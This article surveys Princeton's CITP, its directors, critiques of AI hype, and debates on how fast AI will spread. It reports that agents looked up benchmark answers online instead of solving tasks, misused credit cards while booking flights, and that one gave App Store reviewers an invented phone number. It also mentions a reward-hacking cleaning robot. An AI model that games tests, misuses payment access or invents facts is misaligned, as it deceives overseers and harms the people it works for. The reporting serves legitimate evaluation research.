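# Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: its directors and their views on AI

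## The center, its directors and Ed Felten's work in government

The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) is a research center at Princeton University where computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers study how digital technology affects society. Princeton's engineering school and its school of public and international affairs run it. The center first became known for its work on voting machines, privacy and copyright, and much of its research is now on artificial intelligence (AI). Its director, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is one of the best-known critics of inflated claims about AI and of the expectation that AI will become uncontrollable. His usual co-author is Sayash Kapoor, who came to the center as a doctoral student.

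### Founding and work

Princeton University's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005) announced the center that December and introduced the computer security expert Ed Felten as its first director. Felten argued for the center on the grounds that officials were making law about technology they did not understand, while engineers often gave no thought to the social effects of what they built. Sources differ on the founding year, most likely because the university announced the center well before its work began. It planned to raise money first and take up a first research topic in fall 2006. A 2010 profile in Princeton Alumni Weekly dated the founding to 2005–06. Some reference works give 2007, which is probably when regular activity started.

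Felten had come to policy through a legal fight. In 2000 a group of music and electronics companies offered a prize to anyone who could defeat their copy-protection system. Felten and several colleagues defeated it, and the companies then invoked copyright law against them, arguing that a paper describing the method was itself a tool for piracy. The companies backed down, but two academic years later Felten spent the year at Stanford Law School studying the laws involved.

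The center kept taking products apart to see whether they did what their sellers promised. Its lounge displayed a voting machine that researchers had hacked to play Pac-Man. Felten told Princeton Alumni Weekly that lawyers dominated Harvard's larger Berkman Center, while Princeton brought more engineers to the same questions. The center's budget for visitors, events and non-faculty staff was then about $500,000 a year, including seed money from Microsoft. Felten had testified as an expert for the government in its antitrust case against the company. Asked whether such money compromised the center, he said its papers went through peer review and would be judged on their arguments.

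Besides research, the center runs a technology policy clinic, a certificate program for undergraduates, a summer internship in public interest technology, and fellowships for visiting scholars and people early in their careers. In 2025 it added a fellowship for technologists who want to work on policy.

### Directors and faculty

Felten led the center for about its first 13 years, with two absences for government work. *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist* (Princeton University, 2010) names Margaret Martonosi as acting director during the first absence, and *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer* (Huber, 2015) names Nick Feamster for the second. The later directors' terms come from *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy* (Rouse, 2023). The notice is dated June 2023, but Rouse plainly wrote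 it in 2022, since it describes Matthew Salganik as still in office and Prateek Mittal as about to start.

| Director | Field | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Felten | Computer science | 2005 to about 2019 |
| Margaret Martonosi (acting) | Computer engineering | During Felten's leave from January 2011 |
| Nick Feamster (acting) | Network security | During Felten's leave from June 2015 |
| Matthew Salganik | Sociology | 2019 to June 2022 |
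| Prateek Mittal (interim) | Electrical and computer engineering | July 2022 to June 2023 |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer science | Since July 2023 |

Narayanan first became known for showing that people can be identified in supposedly anonymous data. He later studied web tracking, cultural bias in machine learning, and the "dark patterns" that shopping sites use to steer customers into choices they did not intend. He then turned to the related subject of claims about AI. Kapoor, a computer scientist whose doctoral adviser was Narayanan, won the Jacobus Fellowship, which Princeton Engineering's *Center for Information Technology Policy* describes as the university's top honor for graduate students. The two wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay "AI as Normal Technology".

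Several other members of the center's faculty work on AI:

- Prateek Mittal studies attacks on machine-learning systems and how well the safety training of models holds up.
- Matthew Salganik organized a large test of how well software can predict the course of people's lives.
- Peter Henderson works on AI and the law, and on the safety of language models.
- Aleksandra Korolova audits the algorithms that decide who sees which advertisement.
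- Lydia Liu studies what algorithmic decisions do to people's welfare over time.
- Olga Russakovsky works on computer vision and on bias in the image collections that train it.
- Jaime Fernández Fisac looks for safety guarantees for robots and AI systems that deal with people.
- Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and lawyer, became the US Justice Department's first chief AI officer in 2024.

### Felten in Washington

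Felten had opened the path into government that Mayer took. In January 2011 Felten became the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. His job was to advise the commission on matters such as online privacy and antitrust cases in the technology industry. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *CITP director Felten to join Federal Trade Commission* announced a one-year leave, but Felten stayed at the FTC until August 2012.

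Felten's second post was at the White House, as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer from May 2015 (full-time from June) until the Obama administration ended in January 2017. The government had just discovered that hackers had broken into its personnel office and taken the records of much of its workforce. Felten worked on the response, though cybersecurity probably took up less of the job than Felten would have guessed. In a 2017 Princeton University interview, *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy*, Felten recalled spending more time on AI than on anything else and described the role as "quarterback". Felten gave several reasons for the work on AI: the largest technology companies were calling it their most important subject, machines had begun to match people at tasks such as recognizing images, and public figures including Stephen Hawking and Elon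 Musk had warned of losing control of a superhuman machine.

The White House began the work by holding five public workshops with universities and other partners between May 24 and July 7, 2016. The workshops, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, covered subjects from law to safety and control, and more than 2,000 people attended. A public request for comments drew 161 responses. Meanwhile, a new interagency subcommittee on machine learning, co-chaired by Felten, drafted the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which appeared that October.

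Many of the council's 23 recommendations concern the government's own competence. It advised agencies to have senior technical experts when regulating products that contain AI, to release public data for training AI, and to fund long-term basic research, which private firms tend to neglect. The council was cautious about regulation. Where existing rules already cover a risk, it said, officials should first ask whether those rules are enough. Most people who submitted comments opposed broad regulation of AI research, and the council did not propose any.

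The recommendations closest to the center's later work concern decisions about individuals. Speakers at the workshops had brought up software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and evidence from the news organization ProPublica that one such tool was racially biased. The council wanted federal agencies to take extra care to ensure, with testing, that such systems are effective and fair, and to review the terms of federal grants that pay for them in the states. It also explained how a system can be biased even if its developers are not. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names, and the model learns to flag first names that nobody else has. It will then wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group with its own names, because there are few of them.

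The council fairly described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until people could neither understand nor control the result. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", arguing that the right policies for the near and middle term are almost the same whether or not the fear is justified. In its view, dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and funding research on longer-term ones would also build the capacity to handle worse problems. This works only if precautions against today's failures carry over to a system far more capable than its overseers. The council asserted that they would but gave little argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics on the same question today.

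Timing mattered to that judgment. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith called it very unlikely that machines would match the full range of human abilities within 20 years. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that such "general AI" was at least decades away. This is somewhat at odds with a survey the council itself cited, in which half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of such AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more.

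Researchers at the workshops had also listed milestones that might show general AI was near, and that list is more useful in hindsight. The milestones included a robot that can do the full range of housework as well as a person, and a single method that covers jobs which used to need several. Another was "transfer", where a model that has learned one task picks up related ones quickly. The council's example was a translator from English to Spanish that goes on to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. No robot can yet do the full range of housework. But a single language model now translates between many languages, writes poetry in them and handles many other jobs that used to need separate methods, well within the 20 years. This counts against the council's picture of a "broad chasm" between the narrow AI of 2016 and general AI, though it doesn't settle when or whether machines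 will match people at everything.

People who worried about the long term did not read the document as a dismissal of their concerns. MIRI, a research institute devoted to the risk of superhuman AI, noted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) that the council had discussed open technical problems in AI safety and cited one of the institute's papers on AI forecasts. President Obama expressed much the same view as the council in an interview at the time, saying that general AI was still a fairly long way off and that the national security team should worry more about nearer threats.

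### Felten on self-improving machines

About 15 months later, in January 2018, Felten gave more personal reasons for doubt in four posts on the center's blog, Freedom to Tinker. He argued against the idea of a "singularity", a supposed moment when machine intelligence explodes and human life changes beyond prediction. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

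The central question in the series is how the speed of improvement depends on the intelligence machines have already reached. If the yearly growth of machine intelligence (*I*) is proportional to *I*, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant, as with money in a savings account. If it is proportional to *I*², each doubling takes less time than the last and *I* becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* rejects this second possibility because Felten knew of no theoretical basis for it and of virtually nothing in nature or society that grows faster than exponentially.

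Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in the comments. Human population and output grew faster than exponentially over thousands of years, with population growth rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth must hit limits at some point, but said that if it can first reach 10% or 100% a year, most people would call that a singularity. This is a good objection. It does not refute the claim about literal infinity, but it makes that claim much less reassuring.

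Felten's stronger argument, in the second post on CITP's blog, is based on chess. The standard measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points in their games. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially, yet the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Each further gain in rating required a multiple of the resources needed for the one before. If designing machines is like playing chess in this way, intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of *I*. After time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so machines would improve themselves without an explosion. Felten thought this very plausible given what computer scientists know about diminishing returns to computing power, though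 he did not claim to know that machine design works this way. He argued that believers in the explosion therefore had to show otherwise.

Readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale, and in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) Felten agreed that this is mathematically true. Raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating gives a new scale that predicts games just as well but makes progress look exponential. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. The post also notes that ratings have a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly. One researcher estimated that perfect play would rate about 3600, when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500 and gaining some 50 points a year.

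Chess also shows the limit of the argument, because programs that improved at a steady rate still passed the world champion in 1997 and then far surpassed every human player. Slow, steady improvement rules out a sudden explosion, but it does not keep machines below human level, and people who worry about control may care more about whether machines surpass humans than about how suddenly they do. No one knows where the ceiling lies for AI research, or how far below it people are.

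In the fourth post on Freedom to Tinker, Felten turned from AI's skill to its usefulness. He considered a task where a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one is worth *W*, and the error rate is *e*, so the average value of a decision is *R* − *e*(*R* − *W*). While the AI makes more errors than people do, people keep the job and nothing changes. Once it makes fewer, value climbs quickly, then flattens out as errors approach zero. Over decades, this looks like a single step up. Felten admitted that better results in one task may help with others, which would add to the gain. The model also assumes a separate AI for each task, which was a fair description of 2018. If one general AI system improves at many tasks together, the steps could come in quick succession.

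Thorstad (2024) later made a similar burden-of-proof argument in a philosophy paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, holding that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.

### Which jobs AI touches

Felten also studied which occupations AI is likely to affect. Between 2018 and 2021, he and the business scholars Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built a measure called AI Occupational Exposure. They adapted it to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT came out.

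The calculation starts from ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modeling, and from 52 human abilities, such as oral expression or arm-hand steadiness, that the US Labor Department uses to describe more than 800 occupations. Survey respondents rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Call that rating *x* for application *i* and ability *j*. The exposure *A* of an ability is the weighted sum of its ten ratings, and the exposure of occupation *k* is an average over its abilities:

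$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

Here *L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is, both from the Labor Department's data. In the original version, every application has the weight α = 1. For the language-model version, the researchers set α to zero for every application except language modeling. For example, if a job used only two abilities, oral expression with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2, its weighted average would be 5 if oral expression had three times the weight of arm-hand steadiness, and 3 if the weights were reversed.

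In the original ranking, genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest. When only language models were considered, telemarketers came first, followed by a long run of university teachers. Only four occupations appeared in both top twenties, but across all occupations the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.979. The measure probably distinguishes mostly between mental and physical work, and the choice of AI application probably matters only among jobs with similar scores.

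Better-paid occupations tended to have higher exposure scores, whereas the White House economists of 2016 had expected automation to do the most harm to low-wage jobs. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a high exposure score is not a forecast of job losses. The measure is deliberately neutral about whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Felten and colleagues noted that a language model might give a telemarketer good replies during a call, or might make the call itself.

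Other researchers have since tried to measure exposure in ways closer to actual use. *Follow the money* (2024) describes Felten's index as a measure of potential impact, finds its list of mental abilities rather coarse, and looks instead at what AI startups are building. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares a measure from simulated tasks with one from written scoring rules. In both measures, moderate or higher exposure is linked most strongly to skills such as writing and reading comprehension, much as the 2023 ranking would suggest, but they differ on which occupations are highly exposed.

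Felten became an emeritus professor in July 2021 and is chief scientist of Offchain Labs, a blockchain company he co-founded.

### Terms

A few terms from the current debate were rare or unsettled when Felten was in government. An *AI agent* is a model joined to tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks by itself, such as finding a fault in a program, fixing it and testing the repair. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. *Misuse* is harm from a person who uses AI with ill intent, such as a thief who has a model write malicious software. *Misalignment* is harm from an AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. One example from the 2016 workshops was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can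 download and run, so its developer cannot take it back or control how people use it.

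## "AI Snake Oil" and the testing of claims about AI

Narayanan reached a wide public with doubts about products already on sale, whereas Felten's doubts were about machines that nobody had built yet. In a talk at MIT in November 2019, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he argued that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work". One example, which he called an elaborate random number generator, was software marketed as able to judge job applicants from 30 seconds of video, using their body language and speech patterns but not what they said.

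Narayanan sorted the uses of AI into three groups. The first was recognizing things such as faces, songs or signs of disease in scans. AI was quickly getting better at these tasks because they have a right answer that a machine can learn from enough data. The second was making judgments, such as filtering spam or hate speech, where AI would always make some mistakes because reasonable people disagree about what counts. The third was predicting what will happen to people, such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job, which Narayanan considered fundamentally dubious.

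People downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. Narayanan and Kapoor started a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil* in 2022 and published a book of the same name in 2024.

The book's main distinction is between *predictive AI* and *generative AI*. Predictive AI forecasts a person's future, such as reoffending or falling ill, so that an institution can act on the forecast. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictive AI often cannot do what its sellers promise. They think generative AI works, but that companies oversell it and people misuse it. In the 2019 talk, generative AI had come up only in the form of deepfakes. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in June 2026, called it two books in one and said its title describes only the half about predictive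 AI.

### Predicting what happens to people

Much of the case against predictive AI rests on the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, while Salganik was CITP's director. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth, with repeated interviews and home visits. The organizers gave researchers about 13,000 pieces of information on each family up to the child's ninth year. For half the families, they also provided six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

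The organizers scored 160 teams by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Narayanan found that most people expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best models reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple formula did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome.

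This is strong evidence that more data about each person and cleverer methods do not help much, but weaker evidence that nothing could help, because a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and a survey misses a lot of what happens in people's lives.

Courts use similar tools. One, COMPAS, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 137 pieces of information. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that it was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of previous offenses was right about 67% of the time. Narayanan pointed out that even these figures are probably too high. The data record who was arrested again, so a tool can appear accurate partly by predicting whom the police will arrest.

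The best-known medical case is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had sold it to hundreds of American hospitals. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on some 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the system before using it. The company later revised the system.

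Another Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), helps explain how such a system can look better than it is. The system scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Its predictions mostly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of infection.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues made a general argument from such cases. They went through 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data competitions, found 47 real uses of predictive AI and examined the eight most consequential. They checked these against seven objections from the research literature. Several appear in the cases above: the future is hard to predict, the data often record a stand-in for what matters, and a tool may fail on people unlike those in its training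 data. Other objections are that tools make more errors about some groups than about others, that people cannot contest the results, and that people learn to game the tools.

Their first objection is probably the most important, because better data would not fix it. An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. In a well-known case from the 1990s, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Wang and colleagues conclude that institutions should treat any such tool as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the seven problems.

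Defenders reply that the alternative is human judgment, and there is good evidence that people predict badly too. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) discusses a line of research dating back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. A 2006 review of 56 years of such studies found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm deciding whom to release before trial in New York City could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

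Narayanan had accepted part of this as early as 2019. In the notes to his talk, he conceded that simple formulas often beat trained experts, since two experts, or one expert on two different days, may judge the same case differently. But this supports a short public list of points, like those on a driver's license, at least as much as it supports a secret model with 137 inputs. Kleinberg's figure also comes from a simulation based on past cases, so it does not show what happens when judges receive the scores and can ignore them.

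Defenders are right that a tool should be compared with the decision it replaces, and a weak predictor can still do better than a careless official. That comparison depends on whether people end up better off, which accuracy on old data cannot show. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), whose authors include Narayanan, Kapoor and Salganik, therefore treats the use of such a tool as a policy change that should be judged by its effects.

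### Data leakage

Published claims of high accuracy can also be wrong. A common cause is *data leakage*, where the model is trained on information from the test data or uses information that would not be available in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage. For example, one study predicted which patients had high blood pressure using data that included whether they took drugs for it.

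Their main case was the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan obtained the code and data and found leakage in all four papers that made the comparison.

In the first paper, the error came from filling in missing data. Suppose a country's income for one year is missing, and software estimates it from the rest of the dataset. If the software uses the test data as well as the training data, the estimate can contain information about the test answers, which a flexible model can learn to use. Two of the other papers reused the same filled-in dataset. The fourth included proxies for war among its models' input variables. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected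 them, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, a review of 171 papers found problems in 156. The totals are a lower bound, because they include only errors that someone has looked for, and they do not show what share of all such research is wrong. A paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion on bad evidence. Narayanan admits to several failures of this kind in his own work.

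As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form with 21 questions for researchers to answer about their model. A broader group then published a reporting checklist, *REFORMS* (2024). Both depend on researchers answering honestly and sharing their code.

### From predictions to agents

When companies began selling AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor started testing those too. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored automatically. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Narayanan and collaborators ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and inspected the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. This resembles leakage, except that the agents looked for the answers themselves. Others misused credit cards when booking flights.

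An average score also doesn't show whether an agent can do the same thing twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated airline customer service, and ran every task five times.

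| Standard | What it measures | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Coping with faults and reworded instructions | Good with faults, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Confidence more realistic overall, but often no better at telling successes from failures |
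| Safety | How often and how badly it breaks rules | Far fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They added that how much this matters depends on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, but it should not issue refunds by itself.

The result depends somewhat on how they define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. But an agent that always fails also scores 1. If older models never solved a task and a better model solves it half the time, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Real progress on hard tasks may therefore explain some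 of the lack of improvement. The overall score also leaves out safety, where the newer models clearly improved, because an average would hide rare disasters.

### Long tasks in the real world

Benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Companies can train on any task precise enough to be scored automatically, so scores can rise faster than general ability. A capable agent may also fail a task because it cannot pass a website's check for human users. In spring 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argued for another method in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In an *open-world evaluation*, researchers give an agent one long task, usually in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles, and study closely what it did. Luck can greatly affect a single run, so researchers cannot use this method to rank models, but they can use it to learn what is becoming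 possible.

In their first experiment, an AI agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. Building and submitting the app took 45 minutes and cost about $25. Most of the experiment's total cost of about $1,000 came from the agent checking every five minutes for ten days whether Apple had approved the app. The agent needed unplanned help once, when it could not find login details it already had. The researchers warned Apple a month before publishing because spammers could soon submit thousands of apps this way.

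Companies run such experiments too, often with less disclosure. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, published within days, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues noted that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google did not release it or say how many attempts went into writing it. The company also did not define what counted as human help or say whether anyone had restarted the agents by hand during the final run. Code for small operating systems is easy to find online because students often write them, but Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied any. It also did not release the agents' code or logs.

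Rabanser and colleagues credited Google for reporting the cost and accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. One reader objected that without the logs, nobody can tell how often the agents got stuck. That is a fair point about Google's experiment, but there is better evidence from other projects. In February 2026, for example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a machine can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

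Open-ended research was harder for agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. A second system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

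Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models. They also note that agents have already beaten human experts at some research tasks that have a clear measure of success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

### What newer models have overtaken

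The case against predictive AI has held up better than some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about generative AI. In their newsletter in December 2022, they called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for talk that disregards truth. They kept this view in the book. On this view, chatbots were useful mainly when a person could easily check the answer or when truth did not matter, as in fiction.

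That is now too narrow. Agents run, test and repair the code they write, so they catch many of their own errors. They can also finish projects that no chatbot of 2024 could have attempted. But they still sometimes make things up. In the App Store experiment, the agent gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number instead of asking for the real one, and the researchers did not notice until later.

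## How fast AI will change the economy

AI agents change the economy only when people put them to work, however capable the agents become, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They made this argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. It became the most influential work either had done, and they are expanding it into a book planned for 2027.

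### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor define a *normal technology* as one that may transform society, as electricity did, but spreads through institutions and stays under human control. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. The prescription makes the prediction harder to judge, because if people ignore the advice and things go badly, Narayanan and Kapoor may still have understood the technology correctly. They called their prediction a median outcome and gave no probabilities.

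*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the core of their thesis, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Many steps lie between a new ability and its effect on society, and people can intervene at each of them, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast the technology improves. Interest in their original essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but they discouraged readers from accepting the thesis for that reason. They say it does not depend on AI progress stalling, so a breakthrough should not count against it either.

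People have questioned the word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* from the start. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cited an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems that company heads could consult on most big decisions. The poster found it odd to call such systems normal. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to contrast their view with the idea that AI is an exception to history.

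In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objected that the word "normal" makes AI look like the next step in inevitable progress, and so hides who has the power to decide what gets built. This is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's future is not fixed and that "normal" does not mean mundane. But when they compare AI to electricity, they assume that it will spread, and leave open mainly how and how fast.

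### The argument for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *invention* (developing new AI methods) from *innovation* (building products) and *diffusion* (the spread of those products through the economy). In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
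|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Costly errors in real-world testing; unwritten knowledge |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits and learning curves |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganizing firms; changing laws and norms |

Self-driving cars show the obstacle to innovation most clearly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose games without hurting anyone, but a car crash can kill someone, so developers could only expand each round of testing a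 little beyond the one before.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the rival scenario "AI 2027", answered this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It noted that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take 20 years. It argued that self-driving cars took that long because AI needed far more examples than a person does, and that future AI may need fewer. This reply works well for driving but less well for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether a new drug is safe, because someone still has to give the drug to patients and wait.

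Much of what organizations know, such as how a particular hospital or law firm actually handles a difficult case, is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from text. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules limit how much they can carry over from one to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a product built around machine learning needs a lot of ordinary engineering. The systems that recommend posts on social media, for example, can involve around a million lines of code besides the machine learning itself.

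Narayanan and Kapoor think people miss this because they judge progress by benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall and use of legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a court filing takes judgment, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the right strategy, so nobody can score it automatically. In their view, the work that would change a profession most is usually the hardest to test, so benchmarks measure progress in methods much better than they measure usefulness.

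Their main historical example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet the economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their plants until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training. Companies had to work this out by trial and error, industry by industry.

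AI does not need new buildings or wiring, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of users at once. They think this speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people must still change how they work. One historical case is not enough to tell how long that will take, but they say computers and the internet also took decades.

### Is 40% fast?

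The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. One survey found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most people used AI rarely. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. People who bought early personal computers probably used them much more. The estimated gain in labor productivity from AI was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI makes the hours spent using it 25% more productive.

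The AI Futures Project considers hours of use a poor measure, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official can settle an important policy in one session with a chatbot. The group also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of looking at the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals buying prediction software, when the boldest users determine the pace. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

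Hours of use are the better measure of adoption for judging economic growth, since a tool that people rarely use cannot add much to output. By that measure, AI's early spread was not clearly faster than the computer's. But the data come from before AI agents were common. An agent can work through the night on one request, so hours of use will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

### The case for rapid change

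*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might surpass people at everything within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar scenario in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor called that scenario's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but said it was mostly wrong about the effects on society.

The main idea in "AI 2027" is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that, with AI's help, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they consider about half of AI progress, and it includes the time spent waiting for experiments. The scenario's fictional company,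 OpenBrain, reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. During 2027, its AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task.

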